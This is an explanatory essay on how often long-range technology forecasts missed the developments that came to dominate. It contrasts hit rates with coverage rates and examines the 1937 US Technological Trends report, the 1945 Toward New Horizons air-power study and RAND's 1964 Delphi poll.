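# How often long-range technology forecasts missed the developments that came to dominate

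## What it means for a forecast to miss the main development

Long-range technology forecasting is the attempt to predict, many years ahead, which machines, materials and techniques people will have and how they will use them. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify which fields of technology would matter militarily. Companies and civilian agencies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Between the 1930s and the 1970s, government committees, research institutes and panels of eminent scholars published surveys of the technology and society of 1980, 2000 or 2018. Those years have passed, so anyone can compare the surveys with what happened.

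Forecasts are usually judged by counting how many predictions came true. People much less often identify the few changes that did most to shape the period and check whether the survey included them. Yet this second comparison is the one that matters to anyone who prepares for a list of dangers, whether a defence ministry, a public health agency or a group worried about AI. A planner can live with a list on which half the entries never happen, though some preparation will be wasted. If the danger that does arrive was never on the list, there may be no preparation at all. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, treat these two errors as equally serious. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they worry about a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon and then meets it in the hands of an enemy.

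### Hit rate and coverage rate

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it describes. Ten years is a common threshold for calling a forecast long-range, though according to the entry on the subject at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, there is no generally agreed definition. The frame of a forecasting exercise is the set of topics, actors and causes that the forecasters consider. The National Research Council counts framing the problem as the first step of any forecast, and cites as an example a 1964 expert poll by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. RAND asked participants for scientific breakthroughs that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Participants therefore had little reason to mention changes that nobody felt an urgent need for or that came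 out of politics.

The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true. The coverage rate is the share of decisive developments that the forecasters predicted. A decisive development is one of the changes that, in hindsight, did most to shape the period and field the forecast covered.

Suppose a survey names 100 developments and 45 of them occur. Ten developments later prove decisive, and four of those ten were on the list. The hit rate is 45% and the coverage rate is 40%. The two figures are close only by coincidence, and neither can be worked out from the other. With a hit rate of 45%, the coverage rate could be anything from zero, if all 45 successes were minor, to 100%, if they included all ten decisive developments. Similarly, a coverage rate of 40% is compatible with any hit rate from 4%, if only those four listed developments occurred, to 100%, if everything on the list did. The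 hit rate corresponds to precision and the coverage rate to recall, terms used in testing search engines.

Leaving out every doubtful item tends to raise a forecaster's hit rate and lower the coverage rate, while listing every idea in circulation tends to do the reverse. A coverage rate therefore means little unless the length of the list is also known. A planner could use a list of twenty items that included four decisive developments, but would have trouble finding those four in a list of a thousand.

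Nearly all retrospective evaluations, meaning studies that score old forecasts against what happened, measure only the hit rate, because evaluators can take the list of events to check from the forecasts themselves. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 statements from 16 documents, kept the 761 specific enough to assess, and searched for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had occurred. A development that none of the 16 documents mentioned could not enter the database. Kott and Perconti worked the same way, from 81 statements about the warfare of 2020. They admit that they did not analyse false negatives, the technologies that appeared but that no one in their sample had predicted. They call this perhaps "a far more profound limitation" than the others in their study, and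 say that the technology forecasting literature shares it.

### Absent, misjudged, foreseen

Measuring coverage requires a second list, of the developments that turned out to be decisive, and one of three codes for how the old forecast treated each of them. A development is *absent* if the forecast does not mention it, *misjudged* if the forecast mentions it but gets its scale or effects wrong, and *foreseen* if the forecast gives it roughly its real role. Absent and misjudged developments are both framing failures.

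The middle code matters because many misses are of that kind. The National Research Council gives the personal computer, the cell phone and the internet as examples. It says early forecasts of all three went wrong because forecasters did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects (a network gains value as more people join it). AT&T dominated the early cell phone business but never controlled the market. Xerox pioneered the graphical user interface, but its management did not see that the interface, combined with cheap personal computers, would remake Xerox's own document business. "Absent" would be the wrong code for a technology that a company had already built. The Council covers these cases in one paragraph and quotes no forecasts, so they illustrate the category but don't show how common it is. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a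 similar impression from wide reading in old predictions. Futurists judged technical feasibility fairly well but showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences.

In the worked example, the forecast might have foreseen one of the four decisive developments on the list and misjudged the other three. Coverage would be 40% if any mention counts, but 10% if the forecast must also get the development's role right. Anyone who reports a coverage rate has to state which standard they used.

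The method is vulnerable to hindsight, because only someone who knows the outcome can list the decisive developments, and that person can bend the result without meaning to. Famous surprises come to mind easily, and a list made up of them will make any forecaster look bad. The opposite error is to read an old statement too generously because the reader knows what came later. *Futurist Predictions* (Luu, 2022) gives an example. Admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller credit him with predicting Bitcoin because he once spoke of a future accounting system that would measure wealth as energy, and Bitcoin takes energy to produce. Luu checked the interview and found that Bitcoin is nowhere near the system Fuller described. The breadth of the categories can also distort the count. Nearly every survey of the 1960s foresaw "computers", but the same surveys may do badly if that category is split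 into the personal computer, the public network and the smartphone.

One safeguard is to compile the list of decisive developments independently of the forecasts, for instance from general histories whose writers had no interest in forecasting, and to keep it within the field each survey claimed to cover. Another is to decide beforehand how specific a passage must be to count as a mention, and how much of the development's real role it must describe to count as foreseen. Researchers who score hit rates already take similar care in choosing whom to score. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a label they earned for their stories rather than their predictions. Luu later added some forecasters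 he remembered as good, and warned that this let bias back in. Deciding which developments were "decisive" still takes judgement, but the safeguards stop the judge from adjusting the list after seeing the score.

### Why old forecasts teach less than one would hope

Even the simpler question of how many forecasts came true has proved hard to answer. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the track record for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for systematic evaluations, found a few, and commissioned Mullins's study as another. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them, and he gives seven reasons.

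Many forecasts are worded too vaguely to judge. Some are precise enough, such as one from 1972 that "the CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000." The measured figure was about 370, so the forecast was close and a little high. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" can't be marked right or wrong without first deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Another 1964 forecast put a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that it comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. When forecasts are this vague, their score depends largely on who grades them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, but Luu graded a list that a supporter had cited for that figure and arrived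 at 7%.

Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The team could verify 57% of the assessable forecasts in the study. Scoring rules also cause problems, as Muehlhauser explains in the notes that Open Philanthropy published with his post. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would *first* happen in about a given year. In 1975 a forecaster described which antennas the deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The study marked this as a failure, with an error of thirteen years, because the stations already had them in 1972.

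Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for someone who was 90% confident in each, but a good one for someone who was 50% confident. Words like "likely" are too vague to show how confident a forecaster was. Muehlhauser repeats a story that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 a "fair chance" of success, and that the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

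A hit rate also has to be judged against the difficulty of the predictions. Anyone can score hits by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Telling whether a hit rate is impressive requires a baseline, either the answers educated people would have given in a poll at the time or a straight-line extrapolation from the existing data. Old forecasting exercises rarely recorded one. Karnofsky also lacked a baseline for the science fiction writers he studied, so he read their predictions and estimated the difficulty himself, and he expects others to disagree with some of his estimates.

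Muehlhauser's remaining reasons concern the design of the exercises. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check them, and forecasters who expect no check have little reason to be careful. Very few studies support confident conclusions about why some forecasts were better than others, which is hard to establish without a randomised controlled trial or another strong method of identifying causes. The results also may not apply to a new user. The best-designed research he knew of, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, used carefully written questions with fixed answer options, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their forecasts quickly, often about things with no past frequency to start from.

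Some of these defects affect a coverage rate more than others. Checking whether a survey from the 1960s mentioned a development and gave it roughly its real role does not require a stated probability or an exact census figure. Vague wording does at least as much damage, because a loose enough sentence will seem to cover almost anything. The missing baseline also matters in a new way, since a survey deserves little credit for predicting more computers if every newspaper reader in 1965 expected them.

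Better evidence has appeared since 2019. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, that particular borders would change. The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat two mechanical baselines, one that always predicted no change and one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists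 had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the coarse answer scale pushed 65% of all judgements to zero. Still, the study addresses several of Muehlhauser's objections and counts against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years out.

The study cannot give a coverage rate because the researchers chose the questions, picking countries that looked like plausible candidates at the time. Ukraine and Kazakhstan were still Soviet republics in 1988 and were not on that year's nuclear list. By 1997, when they were on the list, the Soviet Union had broken up and both had inherited nuclear warheads and given them up. The 1988 forecasters lost no points over this because nobody had asked them about either country.

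## Two US government surveys, 1937 and 1945

In the summer of 1937 the National Resources Committee, a US federal planning body, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 388-page survey of new inventions and their possible effects on American society. A subcommittee of its science committee prepared the report under William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Time's *Whither Technology?*, a news story from the week of the report's release, said that President Roosevelt had taken it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

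Ogburn's background was in measuring social change. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) says he served as president of the American Statistical Association and directed President Hoover's Research Committee on Social Trends, which published two volumes of social indicators in 1933. He cared less about machines than about their consequences. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper feature on the 1937 report, gives his examples of what the country had lost by failing to foresee earlier inventions: it had highways that were too narrow, cities that had grown without a plan, and industries in the wrong places. The committee behind the report wanted a permanent board to watch for new inventions and coordinate the existing planning boards in 47 states and 1,100 cities.

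### Thirteen inventions

The inventions that the report singled out all existed in some form by 1937, and one of its statistics helps explain why considering existing inventions seemed enough. For nineteen inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 and voted the most useful, an average of 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, or fifty years in all. If that average held, most of the inventions that would matter by the 1960s already existed as patents or working models, and the government had time to plan for them.

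The report named thirteen inventions that planners ought to study immediately:

- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell, which turns light into an electrical signal
- artificial cotton and wool made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission, which sends printed pages by wire or radio
- the automobile trailer
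- petrol made from coal
- steep-flight aircraft
- tray agriculture, which grows crops in trays of nutrients instead of soil

Some of the report's reasoning about effects was very good. It asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus farm workers into northern and western cities, warned that the effect on black Americans might be catastrophic, and said that southern politics might change greatly. Over the next three decades, machines took over the cotton harvest and millions of black southerners moved north and west, although wartime jobs and segregation were also reasons for the move. The report also predicted that television would put theatres into millions of homes and make propaganda more powerful. No outcome could contradict its forecast for air conditioning, which was that cooler buildings "may or may not within the next generation" affect southern cities and draw factories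 to warmer regions.

Other entries look odd now. The trailer was supposed to change how vast numbers of people lived and worked, and facsimile was supposed to deliver newspapers into the home. In a 1947 article excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn still could not say how much facsimile newspapers would be used, and he pointed out that readers already had a cheap substitute in centrally printed newspapers delivered by mail or messenger.

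On a generous reading, seven of the thirteen became about as important as the committee expected: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber and television. Even among these, the committee got some details wrong, since the fibres that took over were made mostly from oil, not cellulose. The other six either mattered less in American life than the report suggested or, like the fax machine, spread decades later for a different purpose. That is a hit rate of just over half, though a stricter judge could easily put it below half.

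### What the report left out

The report is better known for its omissions than for its contents. Writers often say that it missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and computers. The claim goes back at least to a public lecture by Charles Townes, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. Townes (1993), in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, gave the committee credit for plant breeding, more efficient rotating machinery, synthetic petrol and synthetic rubber. He said it had left out the five developments above, as well as rocketry, the transistor, the laser and genetic engineering. He concluded that "the committee members missed all the important new and most exciting things."

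Townes had held this view of planning for decades. In *Квантовая электроника и технический прогресс* (Townes, 1969), the Russian translation of an article he had published in *Science* a year earlier, he argued from the histories of the laser, nuclear energy and the aeroplane that nobody can plan research by its expected uses. The article does not mention the 1937 report, so he seems to have added that illustration later.

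The lecture also wrongly places a famous speech by the physicist Ernest Rutherford in the United States, whereas the earlier article correctly places it in England. It counts genetic engineering among the things that arrived within 25 years, but biologists did not start splicing genes until the 1970s. Townes gave no page references for his claims about what the report omitted. They rest on his reading of a long document and are best described as probable rather than confirmed. Anyone can check them against the images of every page linked from the Online Books Page.

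The computer is the most doubtful case of the five. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, the report treated the electron tube as perhaps the greatest invention of the century and listed mathematical calculation among the uses of the photoelectric cell, a form of that tube. Less than ten years later, engineers built the first large electronic computers out of vacuum tubes. The report apparently identified the component and one of its uses, but the newspaper's account contains no hint of a general-purpose machine that follows a stored program. The computer could therefore be coded as misjudged or, more strictly, as absent. Hardly anyone did better for years afterwards. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, an article about failed predictions, reports that in 1949 IBM expected only ten to fifteen orders for computers.

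### Undiscovered, secret or overlooked

A survey can leave out a development because nobody has discovered it yet, because those who know about it keep it secret, or because forecasters pass over public information about it.

Nuclear energy belongs mainly under the first heading. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence for fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in late 1938. Physicists announced and confirmed it in January 1939, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. A reader of the scientific literature in 1937 therefore could not have described a uranium reactor.

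The idea of atomic power was already public, however, and Townes describes how experts received it. In 1933 Rutherford, the leading experimental physicist of the day, dismissed it as "moonshine", and a New York newspaper asked American scientists for their opinions. Two Columbia professors agreed with Rutherford, while Ernest Lawrence of California and a physicist at New York University held out some hope. At about that time, General Electric decided not to start nuclear research. Ogburn's committee could have listed atomic power as an outside chance, but only by overruling most of the experts it might have consulted.

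Fission also broke the fifty-year rule. A history from the National Academies records that a dossier with a letter signed by Albert Einstein reached Roosevelt in October 1939, and the first bombs fell in August 1945, less than seven years after fission was discovered. The rule was an average over inventions that had spread mostly through peacetime markets, and it was no guide to how fast a government at war could move.

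Radar was secret in 1937, when Britain, Germany and the United States all had military programmes under way. The US Army and Navy are unlikely to have let Ogburn's committee discuss it in a published report, even if the committee, as part of the same government, had asked them about it.

Townes was a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) at the time, and two of his friends worked on rockets there under the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán. Students had orders not to talk about the work. Von Kármán did not want the public to know that Caltech was building rockets because science fiction had made them disreputable, not because the work was a military secret. A committee that asked respectable scientists what they were working on might therefore not have heard about rocketry.

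Antibiotics are the clearest case of a development the committee overlooked. Alexander Fleming had published his work on penicillin about eight years before the report. Howard Florey's group at Oxford took up the work soon after the report and turned penicillin into a drug.

The jet engine falls partly under the same heading. The British engineer Frank Whittle had patented one in the early 1930s, but outsiders knew little about the engine he began to test in 1937. Even if Ogburn's committee had read the patent and mentioned the jet that year, it might still have misjudged it. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the gas turbine, the core of a jet engine, and rejected it. According to *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the committee calculated that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly more than one pound for a piston engine.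 Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the estimate was too high by a factor of nearly forty.

Only the overlooked developments count clearly against the forecasters, because a better reading of public information would have revealed them. No method available in 1937 would have predicted fission, which had not been discovered, and radar was secret, so more care would not have got it into the published report. An omission of any kind left people who relied on the survey equally unprepared, and each lowers the coverage rate by the same amount. Wider reading can catch what others have published, and access to classified work can catch some of what is secret, but neither helps with what nobody has discovered.

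Townes gives an example of preparing for discoveries without forecasting them. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director of Bell Telephone Laboratories, hired physicists who understood solids, because telephone equipment was full of conductors and resistors. Townes, who worked there, thought Kelly had not foreseen the transistor, although some people have credited him with doing so. In his view, the invention came "basically by accident" to people whom Kelly had put in a position to notice it.

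Even the omission of penicillin is partly excusable. Fleming's paper was one of a great many laboratory results from the 1920s, and a survey that listed every equally promising one would have been too long to use. Townes himself thought few people at the time could have written a better report.

His list of omissions is also biased, because he measured the report against things that were new and exciting to a physicist. The report's coverage rate is zero if the decisive developments are the five famous omissions, and 50% if television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the cotton picker are added. Neither figure means much, since critics picked the first five because the report missed them, and the second five come from its successes. The report's subject was American industry and domestic life in peacetime. None of the thirteen inventions is a medicine or a weapon, although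 the report did note that chemists were making rapid progress with "agencies of destruction". The Second World War sped up all five of the developments it missed.

### Other American forecasts of the period

The 1937 report does not look unusually poor beside other forecasts of its time. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true, a forgiving standard that counts developments still incomplete decades later as successes.

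Wise found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. Tetlock's specialists did have an edge on nuclear weapons, but Wise's result makes it less likely that Ogburn would have done much better by recruiting more specialists.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. That weakens the case for a project like Ogburn's, which existed to predict effects, and makes the passage on the cotton picker look like an exception. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. Townes blamed the omissions of 1937 partly on the natural conservatism of committees, but if Wise is right, that conservatism did not even improve their hit rate. Like most such studies, Wise's gives no coverage rate.

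### "Toward New Horizons"

In September 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked the Caltech rocket researcher von Kármán to forecast air power after the war. According to *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), the official history of the Air Force's forecasts, von Kármán picked 33 academic colleagues, mainly from Caltech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They spent a year studying wartime research in the United States, Europe and Asia. Their report, *Toward New Horizons* (1945), filled fourteen volumes, with titles such as "High Speed Aerodynamics" and "High Temperature Materials".

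The task was narrower than Ogburn's. Arnold wanted the authors to project the war's most advanced aeronautical ideas into the future, and they had access to secret work that no civilian committee could have seen in 1937. In his preliminary report of August 1945, von Kármán expected aircraft that flew much faster than sound, unmanned weapons that could reach targets thousands of miles away, and homing missiles for defense against bombers. All of these existed within about fifteen years.

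The 1945 survey of air power had access to secrets, but it could not include transistors or lasers, which later went into aircraft and weapons of every kind, because neither had been invented. The transistor dates from 1947, and Townes conceived the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, in 1951. By then even the companies best placed to profit from the maser had lost interest in the research behind it. Four industrial laboratories had begun studying how microwaves interact with gas molecules after the war. According to Townes, three of them gave up and Bell kept only one senior scientist on the work, two or three years before it led to the maser, a new way of amplifying signals. When Townes and Arthur Schawlow later worked out the laser, Bell's patent department at first declined to patent it because light had never been of any use in communications.

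The record of *Toward New Horizons* is hard to compare with the 1937 report's because its sponsor could build what it described. Arnold's organisation bought aircraft and missiles and paid for the research behind them, whereas Ogburn's readers in government did not manufacture cotton pickers or televisions. Gorn calls the study highly persuasive and reports that the Air Force adopted both of its main recommendations, which were to pursue science constantly and apply it quickly, and to set up a separate agency for aeronautical research and development. The Air Force established a permanent Scientific Advisory Board in 1947 and the Air Research and Development Command three years later. Because these decisions followed the study's advice, they should not be counted as successful predictions.

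The weapons forecasts are mixed evidence of foresight. If an adviser says that supersonic bombers are feasible and the sponsor then spends heavily on them, the bomber's first flight shows that the adviser understood the physics, but it is much weaker evidence that he could have predicted the same thing for a country that ignored him. The army forecasts for 2020 that Kott and Perconti scored have the same problem. A fairer test would look at what the Air Force did not control, such as an enemy's choices or a discovery in an unrelated field, but Gorn's account of the study's influence does not include one. A sponsor may want a forecast to be influential, however, and the National Academies, in a chapter on judging technology forecasts, hold that a forecast does not necessarily have to be accurate to succeed.

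The Air Force repeated the exercise about once a decade, looking ten to thirty years ahead. Von Kármán directed the next one, on the military use of space, with hundreds of academic scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, over the summers of 1957 and 1958. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, between the two summers. Gorn notes that the participants struggled with the subject, especially in the 1958 session. Project Forecast (1964) tried to link national policy to new science and new weapons. New Horizons II (1975) looked for technical improvements in what its planners expected to be a period of scarcity. Project Forecast II (1986) was meant to give the Air Force's laboratories new lines of basic research.

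Over these forty years, military scientists and engineers gradually replaced outside scientists. Von Kármán had wanted senior academics from outside the service because he thought they would bring fresh and disinterested views. Gorn finds that later panels relied more and more on the Air Force's own people and that their reports dealt more with technology and less with science. That probably made the forecasts easier to act on, but the people choosing the topics increasingly worked for the organisation that would build the results, which is a poor arrangement for spotting developments from elsewhere. Forecasting never had a permanent office in the Air Force. It passed from one office to another, each new director redefined the task, and no office was clearly responsible for checking what the previous study had missed.

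## The RAND expert poll of 1964

Researchers at RAND developed a method called Delphi that kept experts apart, unlike the Air Force's forecasting panels, which brought them together under one director. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes an early trial from about 1952, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a given amount. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at first, and about three times the lowest after five questionnaires.

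The organisers kept participants apart because they distrusted committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, cites studies in which a group's opinion followed whoever talked most, although the most talkative members knew no more than anyone else. In a Delphi poll the answers are anonymous, the organisers control what participants learn about each other's views, and the result is a statistic, usually the median, so participants don't have to agree.

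*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the first attempt to use the Delphi method for long-range forecasting. Olaf Helmer of RAND and T. J. Gordon, a consultant there, set out to survey the next ten to fifty years.

### How the poll worked

Gordon and Helmer chose six topics: scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. They approached about 150 people to form one panel for each topic, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians made up 51 of the 82. The appendix lists nine social scientists and five writers but has no category for biologists or doctors, although organs, genes and drugs take up much of the science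 panel's list.

Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, starting in the summer of 1963. The first asked for suggestions. The second listed them and asked how likely each was in each of several periods. The third showed where most answers lay and asked dissenters for their reasons. The fourth included some of those reasons and asked for final estimates.

An average of 14.5 completed questionnaires came back per panel per round. In five of the six panels, more than 40% of the participants answered only one questionnaire. Some of the change in a panel's opinion between rounds may therefore have come from different people answering.

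### One question through four rounds

In the first round, the science panel's suggestions included drugs for controlling personality. Gordon and Helmer reduced the panel's suggestions to 49 items, and this one became "popular use of personality control drugs".

In the second round, each member divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods running past 2013. Gordon and Helmer used each answer to work out the year by which that member gave the development an even chance. The median is the middle of these years when they are put in order, and the two quartiles cut off the earliest and latest quarters. For the drugs, the median was 2050 and the quartiles were 1984 and 2050.

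Gordon and Helmer suspected that respondents had understood the question differently. In the third round, they asked instead about widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to produce specific psychological reactions. They also invited anyone who gave an unusually early or late date to explain it. The median date fell to 2000, with quartiles of 1980 and 2033.

The fourth questionnaire gave the majority view that this would happen by 2000. It also gave the minority view that it would take fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and public hostility would slow it. The wording now also excluded alcohol. The final median was 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

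The median had moved 67 years over three estimates. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the clearer wording had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure what had shifted the median. The outcome is also hard to judge, because tens of millions of people were taking antidepressants by 2000, but it is debatable whether relieving depression counts as changing someone's personality.

### Forecasts and outcomes

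A median date in this study is the year by which the typical panel member thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, so many events would happen after their median dates even if the panel were perfectly calibrated. The table gives some of the final estimates.

| Forecast | Median | Quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Worldwide coverage in 1969 |
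| Oral contraceptives or other simple, cheap birth control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Pill on sale in the US since 1960 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by 2000 |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not achieved by 2000 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not achieved |
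| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First successful treatments around 2000 |
| Commercial transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

The gene forecast is impressive for 1964, when nobody could yet cut and splice DNA. The automation panel expected direct links from shops to banks for checking credit and recording payments by the later 1970s, which was only slightly early. Organ transplants were expected to be common practice by 1984, and they were. The science panel also forecast the central data store whose "wide access" Muehlhauser found ambiguous. That forecast succeeds on a modest reading, since commercial databases that customers could search by telephone line opened in the 1970s, but on a stricter reading it did not come true until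 the World Wide Web.

Several forecasts described things that already existed. The weapons panel's list began with small nuclear weapons for ground troops, which the US Army had fielded since 1953, and also included water cannon and tear gas. The science panel's list began with economically useful desalination, although according to the last questionnaire sent to the panel, people were already exploiting seawater profitably in certain areas.

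The space panel did well on the Moon landing, which it expected by about 1970. NASA had already announced a timetable and had the money to keep to it. The forecasts for the years after that timetable were wrong. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' views includes a permanent lunar base and manned flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. These projects depended on continued funding from Congress, which no panel covered.

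Evaluators later checked 61 of the study's forecasts and counted 11 successes. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, cites a more favorable check by Robert Ament, published in 1970, which found that about 60% of the events given a 60% chance of happening by then had happened. That is good calibration, but it covers only about the first six years and is little evidence of how accurate a forecast for 1990 would be.

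The panels look overconfident in their longer-range forecasts. Unusually for its time, the report recorded both the year by which panelists gave a development even odds and the year by which they were 90% sure of it. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds date. The panel gave fusion power even odds by 1986, so if that ratio held, it would have been 90% sure of fusion power by about 2004.

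### What had no panel

Gordon and Helmer called their choice of topics "somewhat arbitrary", but they wanted to cover a broad range of the factors that would most shape future society. Three of the six topics were space, war and weapons, as one might expect from an institute that worked for the Air Force. There was no panel on the economy, energy supply, the environment, domestic politics or family life. Gordon and Helmer later regretted not having a panel on international relations (p. 61).

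Five later developments show the consequences. The first is cheap personal computing. The final automation list (p. 21) includes many computers, but they are used for factories, libraries, tax offices and management decisions, and none belongs to an ordinary person. Personal computing is therefore *absent* from the final forecasts. The appendix (p. 13) appears to list personal "pocket size" high-speed computers among the ideas put to the panel in the second round. Anyone who counts the questionnaires as part of the forecast could code personal computing as *misjudged*, since the idea was raised but never given a role. The organisers were thinking of shared machines. Brown expected that within a few years each Delphi participant would have a console connected to a computer, and RAND was already trying this with electric typewriters.

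The forecasts do not include the oil shocks of the 1970s. Gordon and Helmer reported a consensus that energy, food and raw materials would eventually be abundant (pp. vii and 44). They worried about fair distribution, but in connection with poor countries and the risk of war, not the possibility that a group of exporters might cut off rich countries. The science list mentions oil only to exclude it, in an item about mining the sea floor "other than off-shore oil drilling" (p. 13).

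Pollution and environmental regulation are also missing from the science and automation lists (pp. 13 and 21), although the panels discussed changing the weather, farming the oceans and mining the seabed. Congress passed the first Clean Air Act in December 1963, while the poll was under way.

The study covers jobs at some length but leaves out women's employment. The automation panel feared that machines would leave too many workers idle, and it rated ten remedies, including a shorter working week, earlier retirement and two more years of compulsory schooling (p. 23). It did not consider that millions more people might want jobs. In the United States, the share of women in the labour force rose from about 39% in 1964 to 60% in 2000. Many historians count the contraceptive pill among the causes of this rise, but the study mentions it only as a means of slowing population growth and, in a suggestion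 Gordon and Helmer added themselves, as something to put secretly into an enemy's water supply (p. 37).

The end of the Soviet Union is also absent. The war panel took the country's survival for granted in its 42 proposals for preventing a major war (pp. 28–31). Two of the proposals roughly describe what happened between 1985 and 1990: a gradual improvement of the political atmosphere on Soviet initiative, and a settlement of Germany's division that was acceptable to West Germany and compatible with NATO membership. But the panel was listing measures that might reduce the risk of war, not events it expected.

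The panels foresaw none of the five, but the list contains only famous surprises. A broader one would include satellite communications and genetic medicine, which the panels did expect. Still, the omissions are harder to excuse than the absence of nuclear energy from the 1937 survey. The integrated circuit was on the market, the oil exporters had founded OPEC in 1960, and women's employment had been rising since the late 1940s. A panel could have discussed all three using public information, even though nobody could have known how they would turn out.

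### Whether more polling would have helped

Gordon and Helmer, the organisers, list about a dozen ideas from the open first round that surprised them, including computers as "colleagues", direct links between brains and machines, and the possibility that nations might claim territory under the sea. The last was a success for the method, since a 1982 UN convention gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

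But panelists were invited to add ideas only on their own panel's topic. The war panel could propose any measure for preventing war, and the automation panel could add any use of automation. Participants received copies of all six questionnaires, and some answered for panels other than their own, but this did not let them add a seventh topic.

The organisers also dropped many of the first-round suggestions. After the second round, they judged that the science panel roughly agreed on 10 of its 49 items. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further study at their own discretion and dropped the rest. The suggestions missing from the final list include electronics miniaturised to the molecular level, efficient storage of electricity, and solar power. Telepathy stayed on the list, in last place. The weapons panel lost 26 of its 58 proposals, mostly because a majority thought them infeasible or ineffective.

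Rewording did another kind of damage by narrowing what the panel was forecasting. The automation panel was first asked when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". The answers were widely scattered, so Gordon and Helmer asked instead about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The quartiles then narrowed to 1985–2025 and, after a further clarification, to 1984–2000. But the panel was no longer forecasting how much machines would matter, since a machine might pass the test without mattering much to anyone.

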